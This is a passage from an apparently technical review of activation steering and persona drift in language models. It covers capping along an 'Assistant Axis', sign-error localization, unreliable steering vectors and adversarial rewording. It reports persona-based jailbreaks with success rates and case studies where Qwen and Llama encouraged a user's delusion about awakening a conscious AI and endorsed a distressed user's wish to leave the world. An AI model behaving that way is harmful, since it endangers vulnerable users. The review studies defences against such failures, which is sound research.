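Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models in character, but this may not hold for every kind of question that follows. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session with Claude that ran to 1,242 user turns, and interrupted it at 12 points to ask unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that normally denied having preferences might answer "Python". On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler text of the same length.

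The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, while Ding and colleagues measured replies to personal questions asked after coding. Naming a favourite language is also a much milder change than encouraging a delusion.

The length of the session doesn't seem to be the cause. In a larger test with 57 sessions, the effect was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. Its size depended heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average drop ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 points across five judges, so some judges found no drift. For Qwen 3 32B, the average drop was 0.47 points, and scores fell in every session. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by 0.01.

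### The capping rule

Capping sets a minimum for the activation's component along the Assistant Axis. If v is scaled to length 1 and τ is the threshold, then

h′ = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

The rule changes the activation only when h · v is below τ, adding just enough of v to raise h · v to τ. Because this sets a lower limit, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor and uses "cap" only for an upper limit.

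Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. A reply with activation (5, 0) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 along the axis, which is 2 below the threshold. The rule adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), giving (6.2, 1.6), whose component along the axis is 5. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis doesn't change. The table compares this with a constant shift large enough to bring the lowest of three invented replies up to the threshold.

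| Reply to | Activation | Component along the axis | After capping | After a constant shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding question | (5, 5) | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| An emotional disclosure | (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| A question about its inner life | (3, −1) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Capping does not change the coding reply, and it reduces the gap between the highest and lowest components from 6 to 2. The constant shift leaves the gap at 6 and pushes the coding reply well beyond its normal position. Gated steering against sycophancy also intervenes only when needed, but it requires a separate detector, whereas capping uses the component along the axis to determine both whether to intervene and by how much.

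To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured this component in a large collection of replies, both in and out of character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. They add that this value is close to the default assistant's average.

That is a strange place for the assistant to be, because the axis points towards the assistant and away from the roles, so most of the role-play replies should score lower than the assistant. Perhaps they counted percentiles from the assistant end. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this, because counting from the wrong end would give a much weaker cap.

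With a threshold near the assistant's average, capping is also less selective than the invented example suggests. Many tokens in ordinary replies must fall below that average, and the rule raises those too.

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that later layers can lower the component again. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, and each layer had its own axis.

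### Results of capping

The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Some settings raised scores slightly.

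Many jailbreaks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The same requests without a persona produced harmful responses at most 4.5% of the time. The researchers appear to have chosen the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results may be a little better than they would be on new prompts.

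These jailbreaks impose a character from the start, so they don't test gradual drift. The evidence on drift comes from a few case studies, in which Lu and colleagues replayed a conversation with the same user messages and capping switched on:

- A user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged about AI consciousness and steered them towards healthier behaviour.
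- A distressed user withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be their constant companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, it still offered support but suggested contact with others.
- In a similar conversation, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress.

The improvements are large, but the researchers picked the conversations, and a real user would have responded differently to the capped replies. They could have run their 100 therapy-like conversations with and without the cap and counted the harmful replies. That would have given a rate for drift that could be compared with the one for jailbreaks.

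In another case, Qwen returned to the assistant end without capping. A jailbreak had made it act as an insider-trading broker, but after several ordinary requests for explanations, it refused to answer a question about fake passports in half of the runs. This supports the idea that the latest messages matter most.

Lu and colleagues didn't compare capping with a simpler alternative, a reminder in the prompt. Ding and colleagues restored assistant-like answers in nearly all their models by inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens. But the exchange included an explicit statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and several test questions were about preferences. Such an exchange might be much less effective with a distressed user.

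### Is capping better than a constant shift?

Lu and colleagues also found that a constant shift towards the assistant made jailbreaks less successful. However, they report benchmark scores only for capping, so the expectation that capping has fewer side effects for the same reduction in harm remains untested.

A constant shift can do about as well when only harm is measured. Yoo and colleagues used a different persona jailbreak on Qwen 3 32B in nine languages, and a shift at the middle layer reduced the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%, a relative drop of 55%.

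Adding a constant vector along the Assistant Axis didn't reverse the effects of long coding sessions. Ding and colleagues tried this on the same model at layer 32, at three strengths. The component along the axis recovered as intended, but the replies became slightly less assistant-like (by 0.24 points). They didn't check whether steering had made the text less fluent, which could explain the fall. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a normal position on the axis as proof of normal behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried capping on this test.

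### Users who want a different character

Capping does not distinguish unwanted drift from a character the user asked for. Requests for a particular authorial voice move the model away from the assistant end, so the cap will often apply to them. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play. In the insider-trading case, the capped model still took on the role but redirected requests to ethical alternatives. This works well against a jailbreak but would be less useful to a novelist who needs a convincing villain.

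Pushing a model too strongly towards the assistant persona might make it break character. When Danilov and colleagues amplified certain assistant features in Gemma 3 4B, the model interrupted a role to comment on how it would play the character. Models may already be too restrained when they play characters, and a cap could make this worse. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played the characters in replays of forty stories. The characters stayed recognisable, but the models' default tendencies limited what the characters did, and the plots moved away from the originals.

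An operator could switch the cap off for role-play, but persona jailbreaks also look like role-play requests. Lowering the threshold would allow more freedom but weaken the protection.

The cap may also affect people who write in languages other than English. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default state was above the published threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages they tested, and furthest below in languages with little text on the web. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in all 30. They didn't measure whether this makes the replies worse. The axes also differed between languages, with cosine similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. But in their steering tests, using a language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful assistance by only about two percentage points.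 Recalibrating the threshold for each language may therefore matter more than recomputing the axis.

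## Whether finding a component shows where to intervene

Most of the methods so far first find a component involved in the inconsistency and then change it. Studies often run together four claims about such a component, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| It predicts the behaviour | Train a probe on its activations and score the probe on new inputs |
| It contributes to the behaviour | Remove or patch its output, and compare with doing the same to random components |
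| It is sufficient for the behaviour | Remove everything else, or copy its output into a run that lacks the behaviour |
| Changing it is a good remedy | Make the change on new inputs, including ones the model already handles well, and compare with other places and simpler fixes |

A component can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In MedGemma-4B, the features that best predicted flips had little effect when clamped. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained a model to report when someone had steered it. It found that no small group of heads was necessary for this, but that adding one vector near the output was sufficient.

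A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search for the edit that best changed a model's truthfulness at each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. Editing five of the heads gave close to the best possible result, but none of the five had an accurate probe. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a related point about editing weights. A successful edit at a located component doesn't show that the component was necessary or the best place to edit.

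### Finding the layers that write a wrong sign

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tested several of these claims on the same components. It studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where the rule requires a plus. These errors make a good test case because each one happens at a single known token, although they don't come from rewording.

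The study covers five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. The researchers collected 1,528 cases from wrong solutions and 1,725 from correct ones. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign. They chose the layers on one batch of problems and fixed their predictions before scoring a second batch.

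Under the logit lens, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. This alone is not very informative, because correct signs mostly peaked late too, and any model's next-token prediction has to be final by the last layer.

Removing components is a stronger test. Removing a single attention head changed the lead by at most 0.46 logits in most settings. Removing the sign-related part of five late MLP layers together reduced the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but had almost no effect in Mistral and Phi-4. In Phi-4, removing five random layers reduced the lead on determinants by 2.70 logits on average, compared with 0.19 for the five chosen layers.

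Gemma is an exception to the result for heads. On integration, removing one head lowered the lead by 1.01 logits in the first batch, and removing another raised it by 1.36. In the second batch, removing all the heads that pushed towards the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80, close to the 0.91 for the MLP layers. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads matter less, but they compare averages over different sets of errors. The 0.80 for the heads covers all errors, while the 1.73 they use for the MLP layers covers only errors with a large lead.

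### Steering at the same layers

To steer, the researchers took the direction d that raises the logit for minus and lowers the logit for plus, scaled it to length 1, and changed the output h of two late MLP layers to

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

If h has a component of 4 along d, α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 3 changes it to −8. The table shows the results at α = 3, next to the effect of removing the five layers.

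| Model and task | Change in lead after removal | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | −4.25 | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, integration | −7.09 | 21 of 26 (81%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | −2.52 | 11 of 39 (28%) | 66 of 159 (42%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, integration | −0.98 | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0 of 50 |
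| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | −1.24 | 33 of 84 (39%) | 74 of 126 (59%) |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | −0.91 | 33 of 61 (54%) | 64 of 175 (37%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | −0.32 | 62 of 185 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integration | −0.34 | 69 of 91 (76%) | 86 of 114 (75%) |
| Phi-4-14B, determinants | −0.19 | 6 of 173 (3%) | 2 of 176 (1%) |
| Phi-4-14B, integration | −0.04 | 4 of 108 (4%) | 0 of 130 |

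A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of the 923 signs in wrong solutions, so the minus direction clearly affects what four of the five models write. But steering along it is a poor remedy, because the direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is correct. Of the 42 signs it flipped in Llama's wrong determinant solutions, 33 had been wrong and nine had been right. It also broke another 131 correct signs. Only Qwen on integration had a useful number of corrections and no broken answers, and that result comes from 85 cases.

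The researchers scored only the sign. At high steering strengths, the full solutions often ended without a readable answer, so it is unclear how many final answers steering would fix.

The flips are also weak evidence that these were the right layers. Subtracting the minus direction close to the output lowers the logit for minus almost by definition, so other late layers might have worked too. The control layers were in the middle of the network, where the same change had almost no effect. SCS has a similar problem, since many of its random control components were in early layers.

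There is little evidence that the layers are enough on their own to cause the error. Copying their average output from wrong solutions into correct ones made none of 130 determinant signs wrong in Llama. A similar test at a later layer in Qwen made 1 of 123 wrong. Agarwal and colleagues write that injecting the error signal breaks correct answers. Many answers did break in Mistral, but there they subtracted the minus direction instead of copying activations.

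### Why Phi-4 resisted

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on Phi-4, which the researchers call the best-localised model because its errors peaked late in 97% of determinant cases and 100% of integration cases. In another sense it is the least localised, because about fifteen MLP layers contribute to its sign. The two steered layers supply only 19% of the MLPs' direct contribution on determinants and 26% on integration. The Phi-4 results show that a sign can become readable late without a few late layers controlling it.

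Phi-4 also starts with a much larger lead, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants compared with 0.5 to 7.5 in most of the other models and tasks. Steering cut Phi-4's lead roughly in half, which is a large change but not enough to make it negative. At α = 12, however, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering a different layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors.

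The removal test did not reliably predict the effect of steering. Removal barely affected Mistral, but Mistral's leads were small and steering flipped the sign of many of them. In Llama on integration, removal cut the average lead from 14.6 to 7.5 logits but flipped only one of 21 signs.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that how a layer affects the model's choice of sign also predicts how well steering will work. They expect layers that amplify the sign the model has already chosen to be harder to steer than layers that push towards a minus sign regardless of what the model is writing. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama's layers are the amplifying kind, yet steering flipped 81% of its integration errors. They correctly predicted that Phi-4 would be hard to steer in the second batch, but they probably based that prediction on its behaviour in the first.

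### How other components compensate

Removing a component can understate its importance when other components make up for the loss. Later layers read the residual stream, so their outputs can change when a signal is missing. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect. If removing a large output reduces the stream's norm, the rescaling amplifies what remains.

Suppose head A adds 3 to a lead, and a later MLP, B, adds 1 when A's signal is present and 3 when it is missing:

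| Removed | Lead | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

A looks unimportant when tested alone, although it normally supplies three quarters of the lead. Removing both components has a larger effect (4) than the two separate effects added together (2), which indicates compensation.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute their results to this kind of self-repair, because removing one layer usually did little but removing five did a lot. Small contributions that add up, without any self-repair, would produce the same pattern. In Llama on integration, removing the two most important layers separately lowered the lead by 3.46 and 2.62 logits. Together, these account for 6.08 of the 7.09 logits lost when all five were removed, which leaves little for compensation to explain.

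Qwen on determinants is a better candidate. Its two largest single-layer effects were 0.46 and 0.42 logits, so the five layers' separate effects could add up to at most 2.14, but removing all five together caused a loss of 2.52.

Components can also oppose each other. On determinants, two of Qwen's late layers push towards minus even when the model writes plus, while a layer between them pushes towards plus. Steering that targets only one side may have a larger or smaller effect than its size suggests.

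### Training different layers of MedGemma-4B

Sadanandan and Behzadan found Feature 3818 at layer 17 of MedGemma-4B, so they first tried to make the model consistent by training small added matrices (LoRA) in layers 15 to 19. They then trained earlier and later layers for comparison, and tested each version on 355 validation examples.

| Layers trained | Mean margin difference | Reduction | Trained parameters reported |
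|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | | |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% | 4.8 million |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% | 4.4 million |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% | 7.9 million |

All three versions removed every flip on this set, so they differ only in how close they brought the margins for the two wordings. Training the early layers brought them closest, although the feature is at layer 17. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that training the early layers stops the difference between wordings from developing, while training later layers corrects it after it has developed. Measuring Feature 3818 again after training the early layers would help test this. If the feature no longer changed between wordings, its original response to wording probably came from something in the early layers.

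The middle and late ranges both have about 0.88 million trainable parameters per layer. At that rate, the eleven early layers should have 9.6 million, twice the reported number, so either they received smaller matrices or the figure is wrong. If the figure is wrong, the early version had more than twice as many trainable parameters as the middle one, which could explain its small advantage. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, though, because the late version had more parameters than the middle one and did worse.

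The comparison is also about where to train, which may differ from where to steer. Trained weights can respond differently to each input, while a fixed steering vector at layer 5 would add the same shift for every input, and that shift would then pass through nearly thirty more layers.

### Heads that were good places to steer

Sometimes a few attention heads are both important to a task and useful to steer. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) asked three vision-language models whether one object was to the left or right of another, above or below it, or in front of or behind it. They made pairs of images with the two objects swapped, patched each head's output from the run on the first image into the run on the second, and ranked the heads by how far this restored the answer for the first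 image.

They then removed heads in order of rank until less than 10% of the model's preference for its original answer remained. The table shows the median number of heads this took and how much accuracy changed when they steered that many top-ranked heads.

| Model | Heads in the language part | Top-ranked heads removed | Random heads removed | Accuracy before steering | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
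| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 91 | 69.4% | +7.9 points |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 208 | 85.0% | +6.5 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 | 96.5% | +1.4 points |

About 1% of the heads or fewer were therefore necessary for the preference, but far from sufficient. The researchers had to keep about 70% or more of all heads, starting with the top-ranked ones, to restore even half of the original preference. In Gemma, removing the top head sometimes reversed the model's preference, because some of the remaining heads pushed the other way.

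The steering rule is

h′ = h + α((h − μ) · v)v

where μ is the head's average output and v is the direction that separates, say, left from right. It amplifies whatever the head is already signalling. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains, so the choice of heads mattered. The form of the change mattered too. A fixed shift at the chosen heads lowered average scores slightly, which is not surprising, since the right answer is "left" for some images and "right" for others. Stöhr and colleagues didn't apply their rule to heads chosen by a probe, so they haven't shown that patching chooses better heads than probing does.

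This rule could make paraphrases less consistent. With the paper's setting of α = 2.75, it multiplies a head's deviation from its average by 3.75. If that deviation is 2 for one wording and −0.5 for another, steering changes them to 7.5 and about −1.9, so the gap grows from 2.5 to about 9.4. The rule would help with a flip only when the head deviates in the right direction for both wordings and other components outweigh it for one of them.

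*COMPASS* provides the clearest comparison with probing. The researchers found that most attention heads contained information about whether a model's answer would be correct, but few were useful to steer. They scored each head by the increase that shifting it would cause in the logits of the tokens that typically begin a correct answer, then steered eight heads near the end of the model. The table compares this method on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with ITI, which steers the heads with the most accurate probes.

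| Model | Unsteered | ITI | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |

In Llama, steering only the top head gave 10.0 of the 18.7 points gained by steering all eight. On the harder MATH-500 problems, steering eight random heads reached 41.1%, compared with 45.0% for the chosen heads and 40.8% without steering. This is a fairer control than the one for SCS because the random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. But Llama on MATH-500 had the smallest gain of any combination in the main results, so the control would have been more informative on GSM8K.

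The chosen heads are good places to make the model start an explanation, but they needn't be where it reasons. The paper's subtitle, which says that the method finds "where reasoning lives", therefore goes further than the evidence. The prompts asked for an answer without an explanation. Correct replies tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steered model began this way and then worked through the problem. Asking Llama to reason step by step gave almost the same accuracy on GSM8K (83.4%) as steering, though with longer answers.

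### When locating has helped

Locating components has helped most when researchers chose them by their effect on the output and a few components had a large effect. Both were true of the heads in the vision-language models and the heads behind position bias in language-model judges, where switching off random heads did almost nothing. The evidence is weaker for methods that chose components with a probe. For example, LF-Steering kept more than half of its gain on yes/no questions when it used a random layer.

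Even a good causal test can lead researchers to choose the wrong intervention. Removing a component shows what happens without it, while steering may push it far beyond its normal range, as in the sign study. The best way to judge a location is therefore to try the intended change there, and to include inputs the model already answers correctly, since the change could break those answers. Yu and colleagues did part of this for position bias when they scaled ten candidate dimensions one at a time and kept the one that worked best on a small set of examples.

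Locating a component, then, mainly shortens the list of places to try. That saves a lot of work in a model with a thousand heads, provided that a few of them matter much more than the rest. Phi-4 may have no such short list, since about fifteen layers write the sign and removing all of them lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits.

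## How steering itself varies with wording and input

Even when it is added at a well-chosen place in the model, the same steering vector can shift behaviour in the intended direction on one input and in the opposite direction on another. A method meant to make answers less sensitive to wording can therefore be sensitive to wording itself. The vector's effect can vary in this way because it depends on what else is in the activation.

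Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the effect varies. They steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B towards 36 behaviours, one at a time, using two-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each behaviour, they built a CAA vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 others. The margin m is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other, and the steering effect is

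Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

The effect of steering on an input is the change in its margin, Δm. If steering moves the margin from −1 to 2, Δm is 3. A negative Δm means the input moved the wrong way. The average effect was positive, but about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

This count includes very small movements, and a margin can fall without changing the answer, so the count doesn't measure the share of answers that steering made wrong. The paper doesn't report that share.

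### How a positive average can hide the damage

In this invented example, steering is meant to encourage the answer "yes" to five questions, each worded in two ways. The table gives the margins.

| Question | Wording A, before | Wording A, after | Wording B, before | Wording B, after | Flip before | Flip after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | | × |
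| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 | | × |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | × | |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | | |

Steering moved four of the ten inputs the wrong way, all of them in wording B, and the flip rate per question doubled from 20% to 40%. Steering seems to have worked if we look only at the average effect, which is 1.5, and the number of yes answers, which rises from five to six.

### Seven ways to build the same vector

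Building a steering vector requires prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that don't. Braun and colleagues created this contrast with three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using these alone and in every combination gives seven types of prompt.

All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. For each type, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. Yet the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (nearly at right angles) to 0.86. One likely reason is that with a filled-in answer, the model has already read the answer when the experimenter records the activation, instead of being about to write it.

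*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiments, also compares the results input by input. The behaviours that were easy to steer were mostly the same across prompt types, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. The inputs that steering helped varied much more, and results for vectors built from worked examples alone often correlated negatively with those for the other vectors. Two vectors could therefore produce the same average improvement while helping on different inputs.

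The test questions all had the same plain format, so these results concern the prompts used to build a vector, not a user's wording. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in the model Gemma 3 12B, a vector's effect depended mainly on where it was applied, not where it came from. Some vectors had no effect on the questions used to build them but worked on a different set.

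Part of the variation may come from the answer format. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, for many behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. The effect depended partly on irrelevant features of the answer choices, even though the training data was balanced across those features.

### Properties that predict success

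Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours will be easy to steer. One is directional agreement, which means that the difference between the two activations in each training pair points in nearly the same direction as the average difference. The other is separation, which means that the activations with and without the behaviour overlap little along the steering direction. Both were associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

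The thesis reports average effects between 2.12 and 3.15 logits on the six most steerable behaviours, though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs. On the six least steerable behaviours, it had the opposite effect on about half of inputs, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

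SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here v is the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. If v has length 4 and each variance is 8, the ratio is 16/16 = 1. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how fast the average margin rose as steering strength increased. It is a useful check before any steering experiment, but it predicts an average effect, which can hide inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction.

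Directional agreement also seems to be a poor way to choose between types of prompt. In the thesis, instructions without a filled-in answer made the differences agree so closely that ten pairs usually gave almost the same vector as the full set. But these vectors steered no better than those from other types of prompt. Every pair contained the same two instructions, so some of the agreement probably reflected the text of the instructions rather than the behaviour.

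Another check, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), uses the logit lens to measure how often the correct next token already ranks first at each layer. Across 24 pairs of answer classes and five models, the highest rate at any layer correlated with the effect of steering (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). The check also helped to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, factual answers didn't appear under the logit lens until the late layers, and steering at the middle layer had no effect on them.

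These tests used single-token completions, so the result may not carry over to consistency, which no single token represents. The correlation was also weak (0.18) across five more varied tasks.

### Steering questions that have been reworded

A steering vector built from clean questions may lose its effect when users phrase their questions differently. Le and Le (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, using five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and six sets of yes/no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. They compared four steering methods: the average difference, the main direction of variation in the activations, a probe's direction (ITI), and ODESteer, which adapts the steering to the current activation.

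Three automatic attacks reworded the questions. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, TextBugger mainly introduces typos, and BERT-Attack uses a language model to find words that fit the context. Each attack starts with the word that most affects the steered answer. It picks the replacement that most lowers the probability of the intended answer, provided that the new question is still similar in meaning according to an automatic score. It stops when that probability drops below 0.3.

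In the paper, this probability ended up near or below 0.25, mostly because of the stopping rule. The steering effect is more informative because it compares steered and unsteered runs on the same reworded question. The table shows the results for conscientiousness with average-difference vectors.

| Model | Moved the right way, original wording | Moved the right way, reworded | Effect weaker after rewording |
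|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 50% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 52% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 41% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53% | 59% | 50% |

Steering worked well on the original wording in only two of the five models, and both lost most of that advantage when the wording changed. The largest drop in the study was 65 percentage points, from 93% to 28%, for Qwen3-14B on questions about building alliances. The other three models had little advantage to lose, because steering moved only about half of the questions the right way on the original wording.

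For other traits and methods, many of the rates are exactly 50% with both wordings. A vector that pushed every answer towards yes would produce this if yes were the intended answer to half of the questions.

Le and Le found that rewording weakened the effect of steering on 19% to 98% of inputs, depending on the model, trait and method, though they conclude that it weakens on nearly every input. If rewording changed the effect at random, it would weaken on about half of them.

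The attacks also search for the most damaging rewording, so an ordinary paraphrase would probably do less harm. Testing the same number of random synonym swaps would show the size of the difference.

Steering results often differ widely between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

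### The best layer can move too

Le and Le chose the steering layer with LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by how well it separates the two sets of activations and how consistent the training pairs are. Braun and colleagues found that much the same properties predict whether steering succeeds.

Le and Le reworded the training questions and scored the layers again. According to the abstract, the top layer moved by up to 17 positions, but the paper's tables include average shifts of 20 and 21. Most shifts were smaller, and with average-difference vectors, 26 of the 30 were under ten positions.

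They also steered at every layer to find which one worked best. For Qwen3-14B on conscientiousness, LayerNavigator's choice was one layer away from the best with the original training questions and 15 away with the reworded ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the distance fell from 23 to 5, so the choice was poor even with the clean, original questions. Operators normally pick the layer once, before any user types a question, so this instability matters mainly to people who build vectors from messy prompts.

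Building the vectors from reworded questions, a form of adversarial training, improved the average-difference and main-direction vectors on reworded test questions in the larger models, usually without making them worse on the original wording. ITI improved less and ODESteer hardly at all. LayerNavigator often failed to pick the layer where the new vectors worked best, so relying on it would lose some of the benefit. The training and test questions came from the same three attacks, so it is unclear whether the new vectors would also work better on other kinds of rewording.

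### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict whether steering would work on a particular prompt before the model had finished its answer. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or sounding like a caring peer, on 50 prompts and at many strengths. A language-model judge sorted the 1.4 million replies into three groups:

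- Too weak: the reply doesn't contain the concept.
- Successful: the reply contains the concept and answers the prompt coherently.
- Too strong: the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently.

Steering succeeded most often at intermediate strengths, but the range that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. Across all strengths tested, only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and method.

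The predictor generates up to six tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the hidden states at several layers. A set of decision trees uses the differences to predict which of the three outcomes will occur. For average-difference vectors, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.8 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. It correctly classified 87% to 93% of the replies that were too strong, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as too weak.

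The predictions reduce the number of tokens needed to choose a strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success, then generated full replies in that order until the judge accepted one. With at most 20 full replies per prompt, this succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength, and the model generated 11% as many tokens. A simpler search, which starts with the weakest strength and stops at the first success, needed about two and a half times as many tokens as the ranked search.

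This would save little on yes/no questions, where the first token is usually the answer. Choosing a strength for each prompt could also make answers more or less consistent, since two wordings of a question might get different strengths. Fan and colleagues didn't test paraphrases. SCS avoids such differences by using one strength for every input, but that strength may be too high for some inputs and too low for others.

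### What a consistency study should report

For consistency, the closest equivalent of a wrong-way input is a pair of wordings whose margins move further apart under steering. Steering did this to four of the five pairs in the invented example. A study should report the share of such pairs alongside the average change, and count repaired and new flips separately. For example, the drop in flips from clamping Feature 3818 in MedGemma-4B is a net figure, and the clamp may also have created new flips.

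The test should use wordings that were not used to build the vector or choose its strength and layer. SCS partly did this by holding out six instructions. It is worth reporting results for both ordinary paraphrases, which show what most users would experience, and attacks like those of Le and Le, which show how badly steering can fail. Each should be compared with an unsteered run on the same reworded prompts.

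When questions have known answers, researchers should also report the share of inputs that steering moved towards the wrong answer, separately for each correct answer. They should rebuild the vector from several sets of prompts and check whether it corrects the answers to the same questions each time. If the average result stays the same but the corrected questions change, an individual user still can't rely on the method.

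## Training the model to be consistent instead

The main alternative to steering is to train the model to treat equivalent prompts alike. In their first study of Llama 2, Yang and colleagues tried both on the same model with the same number of examples. On most tasks, training improved accuracy far more than steering did.

### Fine-tuning and steering on the same model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make the desired answers to a set of prompts more probable. Yang and colleagues used 500 examples for each task, with the instruction worded in many ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the standard deviation across instructions or, for PopQA, the similarity of the answers. The last column is the accuracy gain from SCS divided by the gain from SFT.

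| Dataset | Original model | SCS | SFT | Share of SFT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 46.40 (10.55) | 57.50 (5.10) | 81.80 (3.87) | 31% |
| RobustMRPC | 67.15 (5.36) | 68.62 (4.47) | 80.14 (2.40) | 11% |
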